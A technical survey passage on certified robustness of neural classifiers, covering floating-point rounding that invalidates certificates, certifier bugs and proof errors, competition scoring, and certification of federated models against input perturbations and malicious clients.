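Interval arithmetic in the certifier does not protect against rounding in the network itself. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, 2025) wrote a certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks that computes with exact fractions, and proved its code correct with the program verifier Dafny. Murray then tested its certificates on networks running in 32-bit arithmetic. Lipschitz bounds usually underestimate the robust radius, and the difference might have been large enough to cover the rounding errors.

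Murray found false certificates on three image classifiers at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, and in 16-bit arithmetic at radii from about 0.0004 to 0.009. Murray found none for test images in 32-bit arithmetic at radii between 0.14 and 0.3, the range people would use for these networks.

An attacker who supplies the weights can make rounding errors large enough to invalidate some certificates. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled the addition in the output layer. In real arithmetic this has almost no effect, and constants added to neurons do not enter the Lipschitz bound, so the certifier cannot detect the change. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes finer differences between the neurons' outputs. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, and the certifier approved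 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. Murray found adversarial images within that radius for 24 of them. With the same change to a CIFAR-10 network, Murray disproved 370 certificates, or 7.9%.

Murray's own certifier approves an input only if

margin > L·ε + E

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the margin in real arithmetic, and E bounds how much rounding can reduce the margin anywhere in the ball. On MNIST, this lowered certified accuracy only from 95.4% to 95.2%. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 36.0% to 17.0%, though measurements from a 64-bit run of the network tightened E and brought it back to 27.5%. In 16-bit arithmetic the method certified nothing. It covers only fully connected networks so far.

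### Operation order and hardware

Floating-point sums depend on the order of the terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, evaluating 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, while 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, both give 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) used such sums as hidden switches in an MNIST network. One version was 98.11% accurate in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% accurate in 32-bit. Another depended on the order of addition, which can vary with the batch size. In PyTorch on a graphics processor, it was 0.11% accurate on single images and 98.11% accurate on batches of ten.

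All ten verifier configurations run on these networks, including β-CROWN and DeepPoly, detected the switch that depended on batch size, because their bounds happened to cover the harmful output. None detected the precision switch or the hardest of the three order switches, although that order switch did not activate in any of the eight environments tested.

These are sabotaged networks, and ordinary ones should vary far less between machines. But a user who downloads a model cannot rule out sabotage by running a verifier that assumes a different precision or order of operations than the deployed system uses. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that ONNX, the standard file format for networks, does not specify the order. *TAO* (2025) notes that results can also vary when software merges operations or schedules them differently, and mentions a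 tool, FPRev, that can identify the order a system uses. According to Szász and colleagues, bound propagation is sound for a deployed network if the system always uses the same order and the verifier exactly matches the system's order, precision and rounding.

### Mistakes in the code

Tobler and colleagues also found errors in an earlier certifier for Lipschitz-bounded networks, by Leino and colleagues. They took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which leaves the true Lipschitz constant essentially unchanged. Because of a bug, the certifier computed a constant far below the true one and reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. Another bug made the certifier certify any input whose class scores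 were all equal, at any radius, even though such an input lies on the decision boundary and has a robust radius of zero.

Many such certifiers also estimate a matrix's spectral norm with the power method, which is unsafe because its estimates approach the norm from below. The method repeatedly multiplies a vector by the matrix and measures how much the vector stretches, and no vector stretches by more than the spectral norm. For a matrix that doubles x₁ and leaves x₂ unchanged, starting from (1, 1), the estimates are 1.58, 1.84 and 1.96, while the true value is 2. Stopping after the first estimate would inflate the certified radius by 26%. Brau and colleagues recommend Gram iteration, which repeatedly squares the matrix and approaches the norm from above. Its estimates for the same matrix are 2.24, 2.03 and 2.001.

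Verifiers based on bound propagation have had bugs too. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points by a very small margin while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept 206 of these planted counterexamples, which even an attack with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps did not find. If a verifier certified any of those inputs as robust, its proof had to be wrong.

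The test exposed false proofs from α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The errors in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from a library they both used, auto_LiRPA, which handled average-pooling layers correctly only if the pooling window moved by its own width. The developers have since fixed the bug, but until then the two tools could have confirmed each other's false proofs.

### A mistake in a proof: the AuditVotes audit

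The image version of AuditVotes, a 2026 certification method, modifies randomized smoothing. It discards every noisy copy of the image on which the network's confidence is 0.9 or less and takes the majority vote among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, September 2026) showed that the method's certified radii do not follow from the smoothing theorem.

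The theorem limits how fast the probability of a fixed event can change as the input moves. One such event is that the network keeps a copy and labels it A. AuditVotes instead used the share of kept copies that were labeled A. If the filter discards nine copies out of ten and the network labels 90% of the rest A, that share is 0.9, but the probability of the event is only 0.09. The theorem does not apply to the share because the share is a ratio whose denominator also changes as the input moves. The AuditVotes proof used the correct event, but the theorem's formula and the released code both used the share.

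For example, suppose the input is one-dimensional, σ = 1, and the filter keeps only noisy copies below −1, which get class 0, or above 1, which get class 1. At the input −0.1, 18.4% of all copies survive with class 0 and 13.6% with class 1. Class 0 has 57.6% of the surviving votes, so the AuditVotes formula gives a radius of 0.19. But the decision boundary is at zero by symmetry, only 0.1 from the input, so that radius is too large. Applying the smoothing theorem to the shares of all copies, 0.184 and 0.136, gives exactly 0.1.

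The correction requires no extra runs of the network, since it only changes the denominator from the number of surviving copies to the number of all copies. Khilji and colleagues applied it to the released CIFAR-10 model with σ = 0.25:

| Calculation | Share of test images labelled correctly with a radius above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| AuditVotes formula, with the filter | 60.1% |
| Corrected formula, with the filter | 32.0% |
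| Ordinary smoothing, without the filter | 39.2% |

The filter had seemed to add 21 percentage points to certified accuracy, but with a valid proof it lowered it by 7.

Some of the certificates that disappeared may still be true, since the corrected formula may be unable to prove them. To find definite failures, the auditors chose 128 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of the same kind, before running the model on them. They searched inside the AuditVotes radii and confirmed label changes for 12 of the images, using 250,000 fresh noisy copies at each end. The changes occurred at 86% to 99% of a lower bound on the radius. The search may have missed others, so 12 is a minimum for this group.

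Khilji and colleagues proved that the ordinary formula remains valid after filtering if the set of inputs the filter keeps is convex. The set in the example is not convex.

### How the competition settles disagreements

The VNN-COMP organisers usually don't know the right answers in advance, so they rely on penalties and counterexamples. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, so a tool that is unsure gains on average from answering only if it is right more than 15 times out of 16. When one tool reports a proof and another reports a counterexample, the second must supply the input. The organisers run the network on that input with standard software and accept the counterexample only if the property fails.

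Rounding complicates even this check. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples slightly outside the permitted region, so an accepted counterexample could contradict a valid proof. Since 2026, the input has to lie exactly inside the region. If the network's output violates the property only when the organisers allow an error of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still gets its points, but a tool that claimed a proof loses no points.

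In the 2026 regular track, α,β-CROWN had one answer marked as incorrect and NeuralSAT had 94, where missing counterexamples also counted as incorrect. The procedure can expose a false proof only if a tool finds a counterexample. In 2023, Marabou reported that it had verified every instance in a set of vision transformers, and no competing tool could refute the result. The proofs later turned out to be unsound. Ladner and colleagues give as a long-term goal requiring tools to supply proofs that a separate program could check.

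### After quantization or fine-tuning

Quantization stores a network's weights with fewer bits, and fine-tuning trains the network further. Both produce a new network, so the old certificates do not automatically apply. The original proof can still help if the change is small. If every class score stays within e of its old value throughout the ball, the margin falls by at most 2e. For example, if the old margin is proved to be at least 0.5 throughout the ball and e is 0.1, the new margin is at least 0.3. The limit e has to hold for every input in the ball, so measuring it on test images is not enough.

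If the original certificate does not cover the deployed model, the user has to certify again. For a Lipschitz-bounded network, the user recomputes the layer norms, since rounded or retrained matrices may no longer be orthogonal. For randomized smoothing, the user samples again with the new base network. A verifier also has to model the deployed network's arithmetic, and Jin and colleagues cite findings that tools designed for floating-point networks do not necessarily work for quantized ones.

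### A checklist before deployment

The attack should run on the deployed program and include perturbations close to the certified radius, where the AuditVotes failures occurred. A valid counterexample from one tool refutes another tool's certificate, but a smaller certified radius or an "unknown" result does not.

| Check | What it can catch | What it cannot catch |
|---|---|---|
| Attack inside the certified ball | Large errors in the proof, the code or the units of the radius | False certificates whose counterexamples the attack misses |
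| Compare with a second tool | Bugs in one tool's own code | Bugs in a shared library, or a shared assumption of exact arithmetic |
| Certify the exact weights, preprocessing and precision in use | A wrong model file, a wrong pixel scale, or a proof for 64-bit arithmetic when the network runs in 32-bit | Errors in the certifier, or changes in operation order that its bounds do not cover |
| Repeat after quantization or fine-tuning | Radii that have shrunk or disappeared | Any error that the original certification method already had |

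## Certifying a federated global model against changed inputs

In federated learning, clients such as phones or hospitals train models on data that never leave them, and a server combines these models into a global model. A certificate applies to one exact set of weights, and the weights keep changing during training. Once training ends, the global model is an ordinary network that the methods in the earlier sections can certify. It is harder to determine whether certificates that clients computed for their own models imply any guarantee for the global model.

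### Federated averaging

Chen, Goldhahn and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing*, describe the standard procedure, federated averaging. Each round has three steps:

1. The server sends the current global model to some of the clients.
2. Each of these clients trains the model on its own data for several steps of gradient descent.
3. The clients send back their new weights, and the server averages them.

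Clients with more data usually count for more in the average:

θ = Σₖ (nₖ/n) θₖ

Here θₖ is the weights from client k, nₖ is the number of training examples client k has, and n is the total across the participating clients. If a client with 300 examples returns a weight of 0.8 and a client with 100 examples returns 0.4, the global model's weight is 0.7.

Clients may hold different classes, different amounts of data, or the same classes in different styles. Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues (2026) note in *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* that the amount of data and the handwriting vary widely between clients in FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters divided by writer. Most experiments instead divide a standard dataset artificially, for example by giving each client only two of the ten MNIST digits, or by drawing each client's class shares from a Dirichlet distribution with a parameter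 that controls how uneven the shares are.

When data differ across clients, their local models diverge, and a single global model may perform poorly for some clients. Personalization lets each client adapt the global model. The simplest method is to train it further on the client's local data after the last round.

### Adversarial examples that transfer between clients

Federated averaging gives every client a copy of the same network. A dishonest client can therefore attack its own copy in private and use the resulting adversarial examples against the others. Kim, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, tested this with 40 clients that held uneven shares of CIFAR-10:

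| Training | Accuracy on unmodified images | Accuracy on other clients' adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 93% | 0% |
| Personalized federated learning | 76% | 13% |
| Each client alone | 38% | 33% |

The attack's ℓ2 limit was 4.5. If pixels ran from 0 to 1, that is nine times the usual limit for CIFAR-10, so the 0% is not surprising for an undefended network. In the last row, the attackers used a different network from the victim's, so the 33% doesn't mean that the local models had larger robust radii. An attacker who had the victim's weights would probably succeed much more often.

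Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, found that adversarial examples transfer better between clients with similar weights and similar shares of each class. But uneven data across clients gave little protection on its own, and undefended models still classified fewer than 1% of transferred examples correctly at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

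Keeping the clients' models different protects them only partly and can greatly reduce accuracy. A certificate for the global model holds even against an attacker who knows all the weights.

### Linear classifiers: the smallest client radius carries over

Suppose that every client has a linear classifier and that all of them predict class y at x. Let r be the smallest of the clients' robust radii at x. The averaged classifier then also predicts y at x, and its robust radius is at least r. The proof has three steps:

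1. Take any perturbation δ smaller than r. Every client still predicts y at x + δ, so every client gives y a higher score than any other class k.
2. A linear score has the form w·x + b, so averaging the clients' weights and biases also averages their scores.
3. The averaged classifier's lead of y over k is therefore an average of positive numbers, which is positive.

The proof works for any norm, any number of classes and any nonnegative averaging weights that add up to 1. It also works with certified radii in place of robust radii, because a certified radius is never larger than the robust radius.

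The average can even be more robust than every client. Suppose one client has the linear classifier from the first section, with weights (3, 4), a bias of −5 and an ℓ2 radius of 1 at the point (2, 1). A second client has weights (4, −3) and no bias, and it also has a score of 5 and a radius of 1 at that point. Their average has weights (3.5, 0.5) and a bias of −2.5. Its score is still 5, but its weight vector has length 3.54 instead of 5, so its radius is 1.41.

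The clients have to classify x the same way. If one client's score for x is 5 and the other's is −5, the average is zero and x lies on the decision boundary.

### ReLU networks: nothing carries over

The second step of the proof fails for ReLU networks. Their scores contain products of weights from different layers, and the average of several products generally differs from the product of the averages. Consider two clients whose networks have one input, two hidden neurons and one output, where a positive output means class 1 and a negative output means class 2:

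| Model | Input weights | Output weights | Output f(x) | Robust radius at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client A | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x | 2 |
| Client B | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x) = x | 2 |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Both clients compute the same function, but averaging their parameters gives a model that outputs zero everywhere, so the two classes tie at every input. If both clients also have an output bias of −0.1, each still predicts class 1 at x = 2 with a radius of 1.9, but the global model outputs −0.1 everywhere and assigns every input to class 2. The clients' radii alone therefore can't guarantee any radius for the global model, or even that it makes the same prediction.

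Client B's network is client A's with the two neurons swapped. Reordering a layer's neurons, along with their weights, never changes what the network computes, so two clients that trained from separate random weights could easily end up with different orders.

In federated averaging, all clients start each round from the same global model, so such an extreme case is unlikely. Corresponding neurons usually keep similar roles, and small differences between their weights do little harm. Suppose a neuron's input and output weights are 1.1 and 0.9 at one client, and 0.9 and 1.1 at another. The product is 0.99 at both, while the averaged weights give a product of 1. But a shared starting point does not guarantee that averaging is harmless, because long local training on uneven data lets the weights drift further apart.

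The server could instead keep all the clients' networks and average their scores. The linear proof then works for any architecture, because the second step holds by definition. But each prediction would require running every client's network, which is impractical with thousands of clients.

### Lipschitz-bounded layers: the bound survives but the margin may not

Part of the certificate carries over for networks built from linear layers with a norm of at most 1. The norm of an average of matrices is at most the average of their norms, so each averaged layer also has a norm of at most 1, and with the usual activation functions the global network keeps the Lipschitz bound of 1.

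Some designs compute each layer from unrestricted weights. For example, Prach and Lampert's *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) introduced layers that rescale any weight matrix so that the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. With such layers, the server can also average the unrestricted weights, as long as it rescales the result.

The certified radius also depends on the margin, which averaging can shrink. If one client's layer rotates vectors by 60° and another's rotates them by −60°, both preserve length, but their average halves every vector. Ten such layers in a row would shrink vectors by a factor of 1,024. In the two-neuron example, dividing all the weights by √2 gives every layer a norm of 1, but the averaged network still outputs zero everywhere.

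Whoever certifies the global model therefore has to run it on x and compute the radius from its own margin. This radius may be much smaller than the clients' radii, but it is valid.

### Reusing client certificates in a one-shot Bayesian model

*Certified Uncertainty Propagation in One-Shot Federated Bayesian Models via Posterior Event Transport* (Mohammadi, Badiei and colleagues, 2026) shows how to reuse some of the clients' work by checking it again after averaging. Each client trains a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, and communicates with the server only once. The deployed model is the average of one random draw from each client's distribution. The certificate is a lower bound on the probability that this model keeps the correct label throughout an ℓ∞ ball around a given input.

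1. Each client chooses several non-overlapping boxes in the space of weights and computes the probability that its random weights fall into each one.
2. The server takes one box from each client and averages their lower ends and their upper ends. This gives exactly the set of possible averages.
3. The server uses interval bounds to check whether every network in the averaged box keeps the label for every input in the ball.
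4. If so, it multiplies the probabilities of the clients' boxes and adds the product to the total.

For example, if a weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4 at one client and between 0.6 and 1.0 at another, the averaged weight lies between 0.4 and 0.7. The clients draw their weights independently, so the probabilities of their boxes can be multiplied. If the two boxes have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, a successful check adds 0.72 to the total. With five clients whose boxes each have a probability of 0.9, it adds only 0.59.

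Mohammadi and colleagues call this total the transported certificate. They compared it with a direct certificate, for which the server ignores the clients' boxes and searches for safe boxes under the global model's own distribution. The results are averages for six combinations of dataset and architecture, using MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images:

| Certificate | Model it covers | Certified probability |
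|---|---|---|
| Local | One client's random model | No guarantee for the average |
| Transported | The federated average | 22.5% to 46.9% |
| Direct | The federated average | 72.6% to 91.2% |

The transported and direct certificates are lower bounds on the same probability, so the server can use whichever is higher. In these experiments, certifying the global model directly was clearly better, because the transported certificate reached only about 31% to 57% of the direct one. This share fell as the number of clients rose from two to five, and it was generally lower when their data were more uneven.

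The setting was also much easier than most real ones. The networks had at most two hidden layers and 128 hidden neurons, and all clients started from the same weights. The random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.00001, so each client's possible models hardly differed. The input radius was 0.001, about a quarter of one grey level.

### Federated training for randomized smoothing

Chen and colleagues trained a federated model for randomized smoothing by having each client use Salman and colleagues' adversarial training on its own data. They simulated 1,000 clients with 500 CIFAR-10 images each and trained AlexNet, an older convolutional network, for 150 rounds. A random 10% of the clients took part in each round.

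The global model's certified accuracy was slightly below that of a network trained centrally on the same number of images per round. Uneven data made little difference, even when half of each device's images came from a single class.

The simulated devices were probably more alike than real clients. A thousand devices with 500 images each hold 500,000 images, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so each image must have been on about ten devices on average. Together, the 100 devices in a round also held all ten classes in roughly equal shares, which may explain why uneven data did so little harm.

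Results from adversarial training without certification suggest that federated training reduces accuracy under attack more on some datasets than on others. In *FAT*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) compared central training with federated training on 51 clients. Accuracy under attack fell from 38.6% with central training to 35.6% with federated training on CIFAR-10, and from 80.4% to 69.4% on Fashion-MNIST.

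### Federated, local and personalized models compared

A client also needs to know whether joining a federation gives it a more robust model than training alone. Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues compared the two in *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022), using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the data divided among 4, 10 or 20 clients. They certified robustness to rotation with DeformRS, the smoothing method that adds noise to the angle, and used 100,000 noisy copies of each image.

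Local training was good enough with 4 clients, when each had 12,500 training images. With 10 or 20 clients, each had only 5,000 or 2,500 images, and federated averaging improved robustness by over 20%. Fine-tuning the global model on local data added little, probably because the federation had already trained it on rotated images.

Personalization helped more when the global model had not been trained for robustness. In another experiment, ten clients trained a global model on unmodified images, and each then fine-tuned it on images with noise, rotations or translations. The personalized models were much more robust to small changes than models that clients had trained for robustness on their own data from the start. For large changes, the two were about equally robust with 10 clients, but the personalized models were clearly better with 100.

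Alfarra and colleagues also tested models between the local and global extremes. Each client i minimised

λ · (local loss) + (1 − λ) · ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the average of all the clients' weights. A small λ keeps the client's model close to the average. For rotations and translations on CIFAR-10, the smallest value tested, λ = 0.1, gave the best results, and robustness declined as the local models moved away from the global one. Almost every λ did better than ordinary federated averaging, so some personalization was useful. The best amount varied for other perturbations and for MNIST.

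All of these results come from a random split of the data, in which every client had the same number of images and probably the same classes. Alfarra and colleagues acknowledge that this split is unrealistic, but argue that it favours local training, which makes the federated gains more convincing. That is true if a local model has to handle every class, but a client that has only two classes has an easier task, and its own model may suit it better than a global one. On a set of news articles that Kim and colleagues divided unevenly, local training averaged 79% accuracy, compared with 61% for federated averaging. The gain of over 20% may therefore not apply to clients with very different data.

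### Estimating certified accuracy without central test data

A client can certify the global model's prediction for one of its own inputs without sharing the input. Measuring certified accuracy requires a labelled test set. If the server doesn't have one, each client can certify the global model on its local test data and report only the certified accuracy. If the clients use randomized smoothing, they must all use the same noise level, because changing the noise level changes the classifier being certified.

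Weighting these shares by the size of each test set can be misleading, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) explain in *FedCert*. Suppose that the model's certified accuracy is 80% for cats and 40% for dogs, and that it will see equal numbers of both in use:

| Client | Test images | Share of cats | Certified accuracy | Weight by size | FedCert weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 90% | 76% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
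| 2 | 100 | 10% | 44% | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Weighting the clients by size gives 72.8%, but the correct figure is 60%. FedCert chooses the weights so that the clients' combined class shares match those expected in use. Equal weights do this here and give exactly 60%.

An exact match is not always possible. Let d be the Euclidean distance between the expected class shares and the closest combination that the weights can produce. Nguyen and colleagues proved that the error is then at most

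d · √( Σⱼ (Lⱼ − L̄)² )

where Lⱼ is the certified accuracy for class j and L̄ is the average over classes. If client 2 dropped out, the server could only report client 1's 76%, which is 16 points too high. In this case d is 0.566 and the square root is 0.283, so the bound is also 16 points.

In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, FedCert's estimates were consistently more accurate than those of the baseline methods. But the server has to know the class proportions in use, and each client has to reveal its own. The proof also assumes that images of the same class are equally difficult at every client, which is unlikely if, for instance, one hospital has an older scanner. The bound also leaves out sampling error, though FedCert groups clients to make their figures more reliable.

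The server's operator may also want to know how the model will perform for clients that have not joined yet. *Certifiably Robust Model Evaluation in Federated Learning under Meta-Distributional Shifts* (Najafi, Mahdizadeh Sani and Farnia) uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how much a random sample's distribution can differ from that of the whole population. With 100 randomly chosen clients and 95% confidence, the share of all clients above a given accuracy is at most 12.2 percentage points lower than the share in the sample. If 90 of the 100 have a certified accuracy above 50%, at least 77% of all clients in the same network should too. This calculation assumes that each client's figure is exact.

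### Weak clients and small test sets

Average certified accuracy can hide a client for which the model works badly. If 19 clients have a certified accuracy of 60% and one has 10%, the average is still 57.5%. Publishing the lowest figure or the full distribution would reveal such clients. In Zizzo and colleagues' tests on FEMNIST, clients with lower ordinary accuracy also tended to have lower accuracy under attack.

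Small local test sets make comparisons of certified accuracy between clients imprecise. Alfarra and colleagues certified 500 inputs per client, which gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points when certified accuracy is near 50%. With 100 inputs, the margin would be about 10 points. If 20 clients had a true certified accuracy of 50%, the best and worst results on 500 inputs each would still differ by about 8 points on average. Alfarra and colleagues found a larger spread between clients for local training than for federated training. Because the test sets were the same size, chance alone would not explain that difference, but part of each spread is probably noise.

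Certifying 500 inputs with 100,000 noisy copies of each takes 50 million runs of the network for each client. Another round of training or fine-tuning by a client voids these certificates. It therefore makes sense to certify the global model after the last round, and for each client that personalizes it to certify its own version afterwards.

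## Certifying a federated global model against malicious clients

An input certificate assumes the trained weights are fixed. Malicious clients can change the weights by altering their training data or sending the server false updates. A certificate against these poisoning attacks guarantees that the prediction on one test input will stay the same up to some limit on the number of malicious clients or on how much they alter their data. Some papers also call this limit a certified radius, although it may count clients or measure changes to training images.

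Plain federated averaging offers no protection. If 1,000 clients count equally, one client can raise a weight of the global model by 1 by raising its own copy by 1,000. A server can limit how far a few clients move the weights by using a median instead of an average, or by discarding unusual updates. But Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *FLCert* that this does not guarantee any particular prediction. The method in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) needs only one honest client and a server with trusted data. Its theorem limits how far training ends from the optimum, so it doesn't certify predictions either.

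### FLCert: a vote among separate global models

FLCert divides the clients into groups, trains a separate global model for each group, and returns the class that gets the most votes. When the groups don't overlap, a malicious client can corrupt only one model. At worst, that model's vote moves from the winner to the runner-up, so m malicious clients can reduce the winner's lead by at most 2m.

Suppose 20 groups vote 14 to 5, with one vote for a third class. Four malicious clients could narrow the result to 10 to 9 without changing the winner, but a fifth could make the runner-up win. Similarly, if up to four clients were already malicious when the server counted the votes, honest training would have produced the same winner.

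The proof makes no assumptions about the loss, the architecture or the attack. It does require repeatable training, so that a group without malicious clients always produces the same model. Clients must also be unable to choose their group, so the server assigns groups by hashing user IDs.

The number of groups limits how many malicious clients even a unanimous vote can tolerate:

| Data | Clients | Groups | Malicious clients tolerated by a unanimous vote | Share of all clients |
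|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 500 | 249 | 25% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 20 | 9 | 9% |
| Phone sensor data | 30 | 15 | 7 | 23% |
| Reddit posts | 80,000 | 500 | 249 | 0.3% |

On MNIST, 81% of test images were correctly classified and certified against 100 malicious clients when the data was spread evenly across clients, and 74% when it was spread unevenly. An ordinary global model has a certified accuracy of zero against even one malicious client.

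The protection reduces accuracy when all clients are honest, because each model is trained on data from fewer clients. Using more groups makes it possible to tolerate more malicious clients but makes each model less accurate. The server also has to store up to 500 models and run all of them for each prediction. Clients need not do more work than in ordinary federated learning, since each trains only one model and small groups converge faster.

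Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) introduced an earlier version in *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients*. It draws the groups at random, so a client may belong to several. With 500 groups of ten clients, it certified 88% of MNIST images against 20 malicious clients out of 1,000. About 18% of all possible groups of ten would contain at least one malicious client, so the winning class needs a lead of about 37 percentage points.

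The random version needs many groups because it estimates the vote shares from a sample. The FLCert experiments allowed a 0.001 chance of any false certificate in the whole test set. With 10,000 images, 20 unanimous votes then prove only that the winner's share is above 45%, which is not a majority. With 20 groups on CIFAR-10, the random version could not certify any image against even one malicious client.

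### CRFL and SparseFed: limiting how far the weights move

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trains a single global model. After each round except the last, the server shrinks the weights if their ℓ2 norm exceeds a limit ρ, then adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. After the last round, it applies the same limit but adds no noise. It then makes 1,000 noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote of their predictions. This is randomized smoothing with noise on the weights instead of the input, so the server can use the same copies for every test input.

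The certificate covers backdoor attacks, in which malicious clients add a pattern to some training examples so that the model will later misclassify inputs that contain it. The certified radius is the largest ℓ2 size of the change to each poisoned example that provably leaves the prediction unchanged. For R identical malicious clients, it is

radius = σ/(R·L·s) × √( −log(1 − (√pA − √pB)²) / (2C) )

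L limits how fast the training gradients can change as the data change, and pA and pB are bounds on the top two vote shares. The strength of each client's attack, s, is the product of the client's weight in the average, the factor by which it enlarges its update, its number of local steps, its learning rate and its share of poisoned examples. Doubling the number of malicious clients halves the radius.

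C describes how much honest training after the attack reduces the damage. Each later round multiplies C by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1. With the default settings of ρ = 15 and σ = 0.01, this factor is indistinguishable from 1, so later rounds do not enlarge the certified radius. If ρ were 2σ, 100 rounds would enlarge the radius tenfold, but for a simple MNIST classifier with 7,850 weights, the noise vector would be about 44 times as long as the clipped weight vector.

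The theorem also assumes that the loss is convex, which is false for neural networks with hidden layers, and that all malicious clients attack in the same single round. Xie and colleagues tested it on logistic regression, using MNIST, a larger set of handwritten characters and loan records. More noise gave larger radii but lower accuracy. Cao and colleagues object that a real malicious client can change its data as much as it likes, which reduces CRFL's certified accuracy to zero. *A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) combines clipping and noise with a weighted median of the updates and proves a larger radius, but the radius still measures the size of a backdoor.

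"Certified radius" has yet another meaning in *SparseFed*, by Panda, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2021). There it is an upper bound on how far poisoning can move the final weights, so a smaller radius is better. Each device clips its own update, and in each round the server changes only the k weights with the largest combined updates. The bound is

Λ (1 + wc)^Λ (a + 2γ)

Here Λ is the sum of the learning rates over all rounds, c bounds how fast the gradients change with the weights, a is the most that malicious clients can add to an update, and γ bounds what the server leaves out. With the restriction to k weights, w is at most 2k; otherwise, w is the total number of weights and γ is zero.

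For a one-layer network with 7,850 weights, c = 1/4 and Λ = 2, the bound falls from 7.7 million times a to 72 times (a + 2γ) when k = 10. Even with the smaller bound, certifying predictions requires a proof of how far the weights can move without changing those predictions. Panda and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be loose and use it mainly to motivate the design. In their attack tests, SparseFed reduced the attackers' success by more than 97% on handwritten characters and lowered ordinary test accuracy by at most 1%.

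### Differential privacy: a limit on the number of users

User-level differential privacy applies the privacy guarantee behind PixelDP to training, with users in place of pixels. The server clips each user's update and adds noise to the sum, so replacing one user can raise the probability of any training outcome to at most e^ε times its original value plus a small constant δ. In this section, ε and δ denote these privacy parameters, not input perturbations.

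Xie, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning Against Poisoning Attacks*, turned this into a certificate. Let F_A and F_B be the top two class scores, averaged over all the randomness in training. The predicted class cannot change if the number of malicious users is below

K = 1/(2ε) × log( (F_A(e^ε − 1) + δ) / (F_B(e^ε − 1) + δ) )

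With ε = 0.5, δ = 0 and scores of 0.8 and 0.1, K = log 8 ≈ 2.08, so the prediction tolerates two malicious users. At worst, two such users could lower the first score to 0.29 and raise the second to 0.27. A third malicious user could put the second class ahead.

Reducing ε increases K if the scores stay the same, but it also requires more noise, which brings the scores closer together. K is therefore largest at an intermediate ε. For 200 users and a network that distinguished only the digits 0 and 1, the best ε was about 0.63. The network was 97% accurate without an attack, and the certificates tolerated at most about four malicious users. With δ at 0.0029, even scores of 1 and 0 would give K = 4.5, so a better network would not have raised this limit. Uneven data reduced the number tolerated.

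The certificate applies to the average prediction over many training runs. Xie and colleagues estimated this average by training 1,000 models, and their main results treat the estimate as exact. They also note that each additional model reduces users' privacy, so a server that used all 1,000 would provide a far weaker privacy guarantee than ε indicates.

### Why the certificates cannot simply be combined

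A poisoning certificate assumes the input is fixed, and an input certificate assumes the weights are fixed, so neither covers an attacker who changes both. For example, a classifier might predict the label from the sign of x + b, where x = 1 and training gives b = 0. Lowering x by 0.6, or lowering b by 0.6 through poisoning, leaves the score at 0.4. Doing both lowers it to −0.2 and changes the label.

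*FullCert* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2024) defines a joint guarantee as one that covers every model that permitted poisoning could produce and, for each of those models, every permitted change to the input. In federated learning, the server would first need to limit each client's influence, because a malicious client could otherwise send any weights.

FLCert trains a separate model for each group of clients, so a malicious client can affect only one model's vote. One could also certify every group's model around the test input. Suppose 13 of the 20 models have a certified radius of at least r for the winning class. That class then gets at least 13 votes for any input change smaller than r. Two malicious clients could reduce the vote to 11 to 9, so the ensemble would tolerate two malicious clients and any such input change at the same time. The drawback is computation, since 500 groups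 would require 500 input certificates for each test input. The FLCert experiments did not include this step.

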